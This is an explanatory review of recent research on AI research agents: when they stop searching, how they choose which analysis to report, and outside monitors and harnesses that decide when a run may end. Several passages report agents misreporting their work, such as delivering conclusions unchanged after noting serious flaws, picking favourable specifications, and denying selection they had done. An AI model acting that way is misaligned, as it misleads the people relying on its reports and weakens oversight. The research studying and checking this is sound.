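Stating the budget gave agents a deadline, and the smaller models often waited until then to answer. The prompt told them that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. With a broken tool, 51% to 79% of the smaller models' answers came on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many searches without doing any better. Their success rates had looked fine, and Qwen2.5-7B's was even higher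 than under the enforced rule.

The stopping rule in the prompt was to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and the largest open model, Qwen3-32B, partly followed it, while the other two answered early regardless of what they had found. The search penalty was 0.05 points per search, against 1 point for a correct answer. With this penalty, the smaller models still answered at the deadline, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got 66% of questions right, compared with 61% under the enforced rule. Part of that gap may come from better handling of badly formatted answers in the later runs. Haiku also answered almost every question whether or not the evidence had run out, so the penalty raised its score without making its stopping depend on what it found.

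In the most telling of these attempts, the running count, the researchers added the agent's own verdict and the number of consecutive useless results to the conversation at every step, and asked it to weigh continuing against answering. Although the agent no longer had to remember or count anything, Δ was still negative for all three models they tested. Qwen2.5-7B scored well in this condition only because it stopped early throughout.

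The remaining option was an enforced rule that takes the stopping decision away from the agent. The harness tracks the agent's verdicts and, after five useless results in a row, allows it only to answer. This makes Δ positive automatically, so success rate is a better test. Success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for all four open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a broken tool, most of these models typically answered at the sixth action, whether the budget was 8 or 16. The harness does not have to prompt for verdicts, because most agents already write them in their reasoning. Detecting these with a simple keyword reader worked about as well for three of the models but failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote a verdict down.

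The rule lowers success when a source recovers late. When the tool began to work only after five failures, the harness had already ended the search, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%. The researchers had chosen the threshold of five using practice questions where sources recovered after at most three failures. The developer of a real research agent would have to guess how long an archive's server will stay down or how many rewordings a query needs.

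Claude Sonnet 5, a larger Anthropic model, was a partial exception. Without prompting, it stopped 12 percentage points more often after a long series of failures than after a short one at the same step. But it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. Enforcement raised its success rate with a permanently broken tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across all six conditions was only 2 points on 100 questions, which could be chance.

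The result held on 300 new questions, with Δ fixed in advance as the main measure, and on a fact-checking task. However, the searches, with ten paragraphs and eight actions, were much smaller than those of commercial research agents, and most of the models were far weaker than the best current ones. Stopping also meant answering from memory, which works for facts about well-known people but not for whether breakfasts improved attendance in one school district. An agent whose searches all fail on a question like that should report that it found nothing, but the experiment did not offer that option.

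Longer searches show similar waste. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that 77.5% to 93.6% of search episodes, depending on the agent, added no new evidence. Runs with wrong answers were about two to three times as long as those with right answers, although the last useful evidence arrived at a similar point in both. Hard questions probably explain some of the extra length. Still, a user who assumes a long run is thorough would more often be looking at a search in trouble. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that the model Nemotron used all 20 search rounds without producing a readable answer in 106 of 203 runs, and Qwen3.5 did so in 43 of 199.

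### Stopping too soon

Other experiments found that some agents stop before they have enough evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which tracks an agent's evidence through a run. It gives each set of search results one point for being clear and one for being sufficient to answer the query. An agent should answer once it has both points and not before. The researchers used a language model to label more than 28,000 runs by small agents, after checking that its labels agreed well with human experts' labels.

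An ordinary model with no special training in search answered without ever reaching two points in 63% of runs. The average was 35% for agents trained to search by reinforcement learning. The paper also gives a figure of 76.5% for these trained agents in an analysis of when they answer. That is hard to reconcile with its breakdown, in which the worst of them reaches 46%, so the lower figures seem safer to use. In either case, early answers were less often right. Trained agents were right 32% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8% when they answered with none.

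Training can also teach an agent to stop on the wrong signal. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model that reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides when the doctor knows enough for a diagnosis. Before training, the model hardly ever chose to stop. After ordinary training on examples of good and bad stopping points, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said. Long conversations usually contain the decisive symptom, so the model could use length as a shortcut. On skin conditions, which the training had not covered, this model did worse than a rule of stopping after a fixed number of questions.

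To correct this, the researchers retrained the model on pairs of conversations that were identical except for the last question and answer. The right decision was to stop if that exchange revealed the fact that made the diagnosis possible, and to continue if it revealed something unhelpful. Both conversations were the same length, so length could no longer predict the right decision. In the example conversations they examined, the retrained model's tendency to stop jumped when the decisive fact appeared. This suggests that models can learn to stop based on evidence, at least in a narrow task where someone can identify the decisive fact in advance, which is rarely possible in open-ended research.

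Stronger agents also stop early when the first thing they find looks good enough. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating software manuals after a change to the program. In 30% of 1,267 submissions, the agent edited the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. In 33%, it missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with an assumption. The lead author has a commercial interest in the subject because she works for a company that sells documentation tools, though the tasks come from real open-source projects.

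In the clearest demonstration, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built nine mock online marketplaces and gave agents shopping requests that each had exactly one best product. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version that steered customers with familiar commercial methods, such as sponsored placement and delayed fees. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 79% of the time in the neutral version and 17% in the steered one.

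To isolate the effect of position, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The agents had been able to see that the product was inferior, so a failure to look further down the list does not fully explain the purchases.

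More capable models resisted steering better in small shops, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in 90% of steered runs when it reasoned at length. It lost this advantage in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, where it bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered runs. In all 50, it stopped on the first page with a product that met the basic requirements. A harness that made the agent identify the user's aims before browsing and verify its choice before buying raised its success from 0% to 80%. With the same harness, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only about 4% success in the smaller shops, so the harness's benefit depends on the model's ability to use it.

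Shopping differs from research because few research questions have one best answer that a computer can verify. But research agents also work from lists that someone else has ranked. The breakfast agent that stops at the catering company's evaluation behaves much like the shopping agent that buys from the first page of results.

Early stopping also occurs in whole research projects. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent systems 100 tasks drawn mostly from published papers in seven scientific fields. The agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review it. An AI judge with access to all the files sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 types, and agreed fairly closely with human experts on a sample of 50.

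The judge found shallow search in 55% of runs, meaning the agent stopped looking while important literature remained unread. One agent had to estimate the climate impact of producing argan oil. Its search for the energy used in extraction found nothing, and the most relevant paper was behind a paywall. The agent used figures for rapeseed and coconut oil instead and never opened the standard databases of industrial energy use. It disclosed the substitution, but its estimate depended on the data it had not looked for in those databases.

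Giving up at the first technical difficulty was a separate, less frequent failure. Together with persisting on a dead end and endlessly adjusting minor settings, it made up only about 3% of all recorded failures. Agents may also have stopped early in some cases because of limits on time and computation. Fei and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not compare failures with the budget an agent had left.

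### How one agent can do both

The same agent can search too little on some questions and too much on others. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search, with a permanently broken search tool. Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45%. On SeekBench, it was the trained agent least likely to answer without good evidence, but also the most likely to fail to answer despite having good evidence. A general instruction to search longer would help on questions where it stops too early and hurt on questions where it already searches too long.

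Changing a model's settings can also turn searching too long into stopping too early. When the tool was permanently broken, Qwen3-32B answered only 11% of questions with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on. But when the tool was going to recover after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of questions before it had seen any real result. The reasoning mode made the model stop sooner but did not make it better at recognising when to stop.

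A simple model shows how one habit could produce both failures. Suppose that an agent stops as soon as it finds something that looks like an answer, and otherwise continues to the end of its budget. If each search has a chance *s* of turning up something that looks like an answer, and the budget is *B* searches, the average number of searches is

(1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*B*</sup>) / *s*

With a budget of 80 and *s* = 0.5, the agent makes about two searches. With *s* = 0.01 it makes about 55, and if nothing ever looks like an answer it makes all 80. The formula does not account for whether the answer is right. This agent would stop almost at once in a shop whose first page is full of acceptable products, and would use its whole budget with a broken tool that returns only irrelevant paragraphs. Real agents also respond to other things, such as deadlines and the length of a conversation, but the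 model fits the two most striking results above, so they need not contradict each other.

Both failures can occur in a single run. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that was scored on its average across six physics problems. By its fourth attempt, it scored −12.1 on one problem but had already beaten the published results on four others. The agent correctly identified the low score as the main problem and made one more attempt to improve it. When that failed, it concluded that the data limited how well it could do and moved on. It then raised its score from +0.38 to +0.79 on a problem where it had already beaten the published result, which raised the average by only 0.07. Bringing the neglected problem's score a third of the way to zero would have raised the average by about ten times as much.

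### What an agent's claim to be finished is worth

Many supervisors see little of a run except its end, when the agent says it has gathered enough. Li and colleagues read 200 shopping runs and found that agents often said this in both successful and failed runs. The statement is evidence of an adequate search only to the extent that agents make it more often after adequate searches than after inadequate ones. Suppose that 60% of an agent's searches are adequate, and that it says it has gathered enough after 90% of the adequate ones and 80% of the inadequate ones. A supervisor who hears the statement should then raise the probability that the search was adequate from 60% to only 63%.

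The statement may also refer to a different question from the one the user asked. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol two preferences of equal weight, such as a light laptop and a long battery life, and varied which came first. Of the products it had inspected, the agent mostly bought the one that was best on the first preference, and explained that the user wanted to prioritise that preference. Judged on that preference alone, its search may well have been complete. A supervisor who reads only that the agent compared the options and chose the best one would not learn that it had prioritised one preference over the other.

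Agents' remarks along the way are more informative than their final declarations. In the experiment with the broken tool, the agent nearly always judged individual results correctly but went wrong in what it did next. Fei and colleagues found the same problem in much larger projects. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work and then delivered the conclusion unchanged. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. It kept that figure at the start of the abstract even though it had noted in its own review that the neural network had almost certainly failed to train, which made the comparison "uninterpretable".

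A supervisor can therefore use some of the agent's judgement without trusting its decision to stop. A harness could refuse a report until the agent has dealt with the flaws it found itself, much as the enforced rule acts on verdicts about search results. This would not have helped with the argan oil estimate or the shopping runs, where the agent found no flaws in its own search. In those cases someone has to compare what the agent examined with what there was to examine. That was easy in the large shop, because a run that ended on page 1 of 88 had obviously missed most of the products. The school official has no page count, but she can check whether the agent looked at any schools without free breakfasts, and she would find that it had not.

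## Experiments on which paths agents explore and which result they report

An agent that has looked at all the right evidence can still mislead, because it chooses which of its results to report. Suppose the breakfast agent does look at the schools without free breakfasts, and analyses the attendance data in 100 ways. Some analyses show a gain, many show no change and a few show a loss, but the official sees only the one the agent reports.

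In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou gave agents the same data and the same question but opposite beliefs about the answer, and recorded every specification each agent tried before its final report.

### Opposite beliefs about the same data

The researchers chose four questions on which scientists disagree: whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each question came with a large existing dataset. The immigration dataset held survey answers from about 152,000 people.

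Each agent's instructions described its belief in one short paragraph. For the immigration question, half of the agents were told that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermined support for welfare. The other half were told roughly the opposite. For the questions about social media and gut bacteria, one group believed in the effect and the other doubted it. All agents were also told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were asked for a particular result.

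Twenty agents with each belief worked on each question, for a total of 160. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent worked in ten rounds, designing and running ten specifications per round with all its earlier results in view. It then picked one of the 100 specifications as its main finding.

On immigration, the agents estimated how much the probability of supporting a welfare programme changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two sides' average answers differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. Forty-two human teams had analysed the same survey for an earlier study, in which the gap between teams for and against immigration was 0.028. The gap produced by a paragraph of instructions was therefore 72% as large as the human gap. On the other three questions, the agents' answers also diverged in line with their beliefs.

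The gap was much larger in statistical significance. The z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The two sides' average z-statistics differed by 5.7 for agents and 0.6 for human teams. Someone who checked only whether each report found a significant effect would have seen much more disagreement between the agents than between the human teams.

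Part of the gap remained when there was no effect to find. The researchers reran the experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any systematic relation between the figures and attitudes. The two sides still reported effects 0.008 apart, a difference that came from their choice of analyses.

The gap also appeared with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and when the researchers fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance. But the prompts may have enlarged the gap, because every round began with an instruction to "recall your perspective on this research question", which reminded each agent of its belief ten times. A user who mentions an opinion once would probably have less influence.

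### How the gap opens

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same average results on all four questions. The gap then widened over the rounds, and widened again when each agent picked its main finding. If *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>10</sub> are the gaps between the two sides' average results in the first and last rounds, and *g*<sub>R</sub> is the gap between their reported results, then

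*g*<sub>R</sub> = *g*<sub>1</sub> + (*g*<sub>10</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub>) + (*g*<sub>R</sub> − *g*<sub>10</sub>)

The first bracket is the contribution of exploration, or how much the two sides differed in what they tried. The second is the contribution of selection, or how much their choice of what to report widened that difference. Both were substantial on every question.

Two agents in the immigration experiment each ran a simple regression and found a slightly negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning other differences between countries that could explain the association, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. A statistician would probably approve of that step, but the anti-immigration agent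 had the same reason to take it and did not.

That step did not favour the pro-immigration side, since specifications that compared countries with themselves were somewhat less likely to give a positive result. The belief seems to have affected when the agent looked for a problem. On other choices, agents did lean towards the option that suited their belief. For example, a researcher can measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country (the stock) or by how many are arriving (the flow). The odds of a positive result were about five times as high with flows, other choices being equal, and the pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows.

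A person who intervened at only one point would have missed this bias, because it shows only when someone uses the trace to compare how an agent treats welcome and unwelcome results over many rounds. Someone approving the first round would have seen two agents with nearly identical results, and someone taking over the final choice would have been choosing from 100 specifications that the belief had already shaped.

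Reviewing the final reports did not reveal it either. An AI agent first repaired any statistical errors it found in each analysis. A separate reviewer running on GPT-5.4 then read a summary of the outcome, sample, controls and method, and judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses, and pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides. The gaps reported above come only from those 137.

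The researchers also asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to judge 40 of the analyses, without telling them that an AI agent had done the work. Three people judged each analysis, and a majority passed 31 of the 40. The reviewers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40. A reviewer who passed everything would have matched it on 31, so the AI reviewer's result is poor evidence that it can spot a bad analysis. The human verdicts still show that most of the opposing reports looked acceptable to experts.

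Both kinds of reviewer were told to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, and not to object just because they would have chosen differently. This standard is fair for a single analysis, but an agent that tries 100 defensible specifications and reports the one whose result it prefers would be expected to pass every time.

### Measuring how unusual a reported result is

Miao and colleagues propose a companion to the p-value, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), which keeps the data and varies the analysis. Take a collection of acceptable analyses, let *A* be one of them picked at random, and let *T*(*A*) be the result it gives on the actual data. The m-value of a reported result *t*<sub>0</sub> is

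*m* = 2 × min{ Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*<sub>0</sub>], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>] }

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares: the share of analyses with results at least as low as the reported one, and the share with results at least as high. Suppose a team reports a negative effect, and 300 of the 4,392 analyses in a collection gave a result at least as negative. The smaller share is 300/4,392, or 0.068, so the m-value is about 0.14. The result is towards the edge of the collection but not extraordinary. The m-value would be below 0.05 only if 109 or fewer analyses gave a result at least as negative. If someone picked analyses to report at random, 5% of the reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

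Nobody could calculate this for human research, because people rarely record the analyses they discard. Agentic Bootstrap, the researchers' method for estimating it, uses agents to build the collection. A language model writes a set of researcher profiles with opposing beliefs and one with none. For each profile, twenty agents each run ten rounds of ten specifications and log them all. For the immigration question, this produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the AI review.

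The middle 95% of those had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same survey could yield a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured in effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader of any one report would therefore have seen only a small part of the uncertainty.

The collection took 60 runs of roughly 15 minutes each, at $1.68 per run, or about $100 in total. That total appears not to include the review of 6,000 specifications. By comparison, the human study took dozens of research teams. One collection can be reused for every claim about the same question and data.

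When the researchers applied the method to 897 specifications from the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. One team's estimate had a z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard, and an m-value of 0.03. Of the significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. The researchers see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by people.

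An m-value depends on which analyses are in the collection, and this is the obvious objection to it. If, in the example above, all 300 of the extreme analyses came from the anti-immigration agents, who supplied a third of the total, the m-value would be zero without those agents and about 0.41 with only those agents. The two sides overlapped far more in the actual experiment, but someone still has to decide which profiles to include and how many agents each one gets. The paper acknowledges that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared collection, but reports that a second collection, built with GPT-5.4, agreed with the first on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results.

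That check shows that two AI agents sample alike, but not whether either samples as people would. *AI “Errors”* (2026) repeated a finance experiment done by 164 human teams and found that AI models kept to a narrow set of analysis paths, with results that varied much less than the teams' did. If a collection of AI analyses is too narrow, ordinary human analyses fall at its edges even when nobody chose them for their results. About a fifth of the human specifications on immigration used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. The 13.5% may therefore reflect both selective reporting and differences in method.

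Popularity among agents is not evidence that an analysis is right, either. In the pilot for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), many agents produced duplicate estimates with the same method, and each duplicate would add weight to that method in a collection. A low m-value can also belong to the only analysis that avoided a common mistake. If 99 of the breakfast agent's 100 specifications ignored the mild flu season, the specification that accounted for it would look like an outlier. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why someone chose that analysis, but a high one offers little reassurance.

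### Stating a belief and asking for a result

A second experiment, from June 2026, used the same immigration survey and at first seems to contradict the earlier one. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs with neutral instructions, 20 with instructions that stated a belief in the hypothesis, and 20 with instructions to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

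The stated belief made almost no difference. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the belief. Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, which could easily be chance. The request for favourable results had a larger effect, but mostly on one agent's conclusions:

| Agent | Significantly negative estimates, neutral | Same, with request | Runs that supported the hypothesis, neutral | Same, with request |
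|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18.7% | 26.0% | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 23.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed even though the modest rise in its significant estimates was within the range of chance. A decision rule determines how the estimates lead to a verdict, such as supporting the hypothesis only if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, and none of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. With the request, only 8 plans contained one. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent reached the favourable verdicts mainly by leaving the rule out.

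Their counts suggest this is only part of the explanation. Eighteen of the 20 runs ended in support and 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. Some of those rules had become easier to satisfy, since only two runs used strict counting rules like the one above, down from six. One agent counted 16 of 18 estimates pointing the right way as support. A rule seems to give little protection when the agent writes it after reading what the user hopes to find.

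Claude Code followed the instruction, so this is not evidence of deceit. The danger is that a third party, such as a school board, will read the conclusion without seeing the request that produced it.

Several differences could explain why beliefs mattered in one experiment and not in the other. Miao and colleagues reminded their agents of the belief in every round and made them revise their approach nine times. They compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao and colleagues measured the single result each agent reported, but Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide any preference in choosing among them. The models differed too, and nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

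A larger experiment suggests that encouraging an agent to find support for a hypothesis usually shifts its verdict more than telling it whether the hypothesis is plausible. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected almost 5,000 runs by four models on three datasets. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible shifted their verdicts modestly. The share of favourable verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to look for support. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Even among the runs it accepted, the instructions shifted the verdicts.

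In both immigration experiments, the agents used defensible methods, and the bias arose as they reduced many results to one claim. The last part of that process was choosing a main finding in Miao and colleagues' experiment and drawing a verdict from the estimates in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment.

Some newer models still select which results they report. Gunsilius and colleagues applied their rerun method to the immigration data with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. The agent explicitly tried to restrain its own search, yet it returned to its chosen analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the same specification consistently. Some of the agents that selected their results said that they had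 not, so an agent's assurance on this point is weak evidence without a test.

### A map of the paths

A supervisor can hardly read hundreds of scripts, even with a full record. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that turns them into a map of the decisions they contain. A language model marks the lines of each script that contain a decision and links each decision to any sentence in the write-up that describes it. It then merges decisions that do the same thing under different names into one option.

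The model groups two options as alternatives at the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. A person decides the doubtful cases and can browse the finished map in a viewer that links each option back to the code.

The researchers tried the tool on 204 agent analyses from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 by human teams. All of them addressed whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The map had 317 forks, most of which few analyses reached. To find the ones that matter, the researchers calculated an effective number of options for each fork,

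*N* = 1 / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub>²

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of analyses that took option *i*. An even split between two options gives 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.2. A fork counted as pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and *N* was above 1.5. Only 17 forks qualified, few enough for a person to think about each one. The formula treats skipping a fork as one more option, so a step that a quarter of analysts take, all in the same way, scores 1.6 and also counts as pivotal. That seems reasonable, since whether to take the step at all is a choice.

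The choice most closely associated with the verdict was how to estimate the standard errors, which affects whether a result counts as significant but not how large it is. Together, the agents' mapped choices accounted for about 29% of the variation in verdicts on analyses held back for testing, but only 8% of the variation in effect size. This fits Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that verdicts can change while estimates stay the same. The link between choices and verdicts is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the choices at random.

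The map also strengthens the objection to the m-value. Balaji and colleagues compared it with Bertran and colleagues' list of decisions for classifying the same analyses, and 60% of the most common decision points on the map had no counterpart on the list. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, including the outcome, the sample and the control variables. A collection built from such a list may miss choices that nobody thought to include, and so understate how much results can vary.

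The viewer deliberately hides the direction in which each option pushes the result, to deter people from using the map to find a favourable path, though anyone with the scripts and their results could work out the directions. The map of 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each, which is twice what Miao and colleagues paid to run an agent through 100 specifications. When the researchers rebuilt the map, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached were the same, but the rarer ones varied. They have not yet tested the tool with users, so it is unknown whether it helps a supervisor notice a slanted path.

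### Committing before the results are in

The near-zero gap in the first round is the best evidence for choosing the analysis before seeing results. Agents with opposite beliefs but no results yet chose specifications that gave nearly the same answers. Their beliefs affected the answers once they had results to react to. Scientists have long done this through preregistration, publishing the analysis plan before they collect the data. Preregistration works less well when the data already exist and an agent can try 100 specifications in 15 minutes before anyone registers a plan.

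*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a related problem. Researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts, can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. The paper proposes that researchers settle the procedure on current models, then register the prompt, the settings, the statistical test and a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards, so nobody can tune the prompt to it in advance.

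They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI tools that could write them were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries in which the second day was no lower in calories on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful manipulation if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The false result disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers also preregistered a test, in which six of seven manipulations failed on the next model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

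The diary result is weaker than it looks. With 100 pairs, a conventional significance test requires 59%, and only two of the results reached that level. Most of the supposed manipulations were shifts of a few percentage points that could have been chance, and chance results tend to vanish on any second attempt. Preregistration is partly meant to remove lucky results, so this still supports the proposal. But we learn less from it about prompts that really do bias a model, and some of those would presumably bias the next model too.

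The proposal has a further gap for research agents that choose their own analyses, because it replaces the model but keeps the data. A chance rise in attendance at the breakfast schools would still be in the data, and the new model could find the same flattering specification. Thomas and colleagues recommend that autonomous AI scientists use the protocol whenever an analysis depends on a language model, but they tested it only on labelling tasks.

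The analysis contract that Ashton proposes covers the data as well as the specification. The analyst must name a main specification and what would count against it, write down what the chosen method requires of the data, and check that the dataset meets those requirements. Some failures stop the analysis, while others require an extra test. To compare schools before and after a programme, for instance, the analyst would plot attendance over time for both groups, check that they moved together beforehand, and look for changes in how the outcome was recorded. In the breakfast case, that last check could reveal that the district had changed how it counts absences, which comparing specifications would not show.

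Nobody has tested the contract in the field, and the experiments with agents suggest two ways it could fail. A partial commitment may not be enough, since results still differed by belief when Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance. An agent may also not keep to its own plan. Claude Code ran on average 2.6 times as many specifications as its plans implied, and it did not follow some of its own rules when the user wanted a particular answer. Ashton expects similar pressure on people in organisations that reward good news, and recommends a check by someone who does not report to the sponsor of the analysis. Asking the AI whether the data meet the requirements is no substitute for this check, because the AI may give the confident yes that the analyst hopes for.

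A harness can enforce part of such a commitment. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to reanalyse 324 published papers. One agent had to fix the full grid of alternative specifications, and how to test them, before any agent estimated one. The agents that prepared the data could not regress the outcome on the treatment, and a script checked the files from each step before the next began. The agents then estimated every specification in the grid and reported how many supported the paper's claim, so no agent could omit unfavourable results.

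This suits a published paper, which already has a question and a main analysis. The school official has neither, so before the run she would have to decide which measure of attendance matters and which schools make a fair comparison. She may not know about the flu season until the agent finds it, so her contract would have to allow a correction, as long as the agent reports the original result beside the new one.

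## Tests of outside checks on whether a search may end

A contract written before a run has little effect unless something checks the finished work against it. Ordinary research agents have no such check, because the run ends when the agent submits its answer. Several research groups have built systems in which the agent can only propose to finish, and other software either accepts the result or sends the agent back to work. The five-useless-results rule in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* also took the decision away from the agent, but it could only end a search, not prolong one.

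### Reopening a run that the agent has ended

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) explain why a better prompt would not be enough. A prompt can ask the agent to check its work before stopping, but the agent then judges its own result while still trying to raise its score. Once it stops, it has no further turn in which to follow an instruction.

The proposed alternative is a monitor, a separate program that starts the agent and controls the terminal through which the agent receives commands. The monitor waits until an evaluation has finished running and the result files exist and have stopped changing, so it never acts on half-written results. It then sends a short summary of the evidence to a judge, which is another language model. The judge determines whether the run has met its contract, what kind of result the agent has produced, and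 whether to intervene. The contract is a set of rules about what the agent may use, how its work is evaluated and when it may stop.

After the judge replies, the monitor can do nothing, send a correction, or put a stopped agent back to work with new instructions. It saves long instructions in a file and tells the agent where to find them, so the agent does not act on part of a message. The run ends only when the monitor records a final status, even if the agent has already written its final report. Agents most often stalled by going idle as if they had finished. Sometimes the monitor tried to reopen a run just as the agent was shutting down. Srinivasan and Paragiri count these cases separately because the research could be complete even though the monitor had not certified it.

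They tested the system on a computer model of the world's vegetation that also predicts how much land burns. The agent had to find a better formula for predicting fire from inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, without singling out regions by name or location. The existing model predicted too much fire in several places that rarely burn. A formula that lowers the predictions everywhere corrects those places but may be wrong for boreal forests, the cold northern forests that do burn.

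In one run, the agent produced two versions of the same kind of formula:

| Formula | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The aggressive formula's global score is better than the gentler formula's by 0.0007, which is within the noise of the evaluation, but its boreal score is worse by 0.082, a serious failure in forests where fire matters. This failure is not visible in the global score, which averages over all regions. If boreal forests made up 5% of the average, the loss there would worsen the global score by about 0.004, and an average gain of 0.005 elsewhere would more than offset that. An agent choosing by global score would have taken the aggressive formula. The judge rejected it because of the regional damage, and the run ended with the gentler one.

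The monitor also prolonged two other runs. In one, it made the agent try combinations it had skipped, then certified a conservative result that kept the original model. In the other, it blocked the agent from stopping at a formula whose score was barely distinguishable from the starting point. When the researchers instead added a paragraph to the prompt encouraging ideas from other fields, the agent combined mechanisms earlier but still stopped after one shallow pass.

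The clearest evidence is the single certified run with the two formulas. Srinivasan and Paragiri do not estimate how often the monitor changes an outcome, and one of their strongest formulas came from a run without the monitor. The judge and the agent were also the same model, GPT-5.5. The judge had not produced the formulas and could see the regional results, which may be why it chose well. But a fixed rule against any formula that lowers a region's score by more than 0.05 would have made the same choice, and the experiment did not compare the judge with such a rule.

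Both kinds of check depend on someone dividing the results in a useful way. For example, average attendance in the breakfast district could rise while attendance at the smallest schools falls. A judge might notice this from figures for each school, but not from the average alone.

### Writing down what counts as enough

*Don't Stop Early* has the agent write sufficiency conditions before each research step and keep searching until it judges that it has met them. In one example, the step is to collect official forecasts of Japan's population aged 65 and over. The conditions require the number of people, their share of the population and the growth rate for 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, along with a note of any disagreement between sources.

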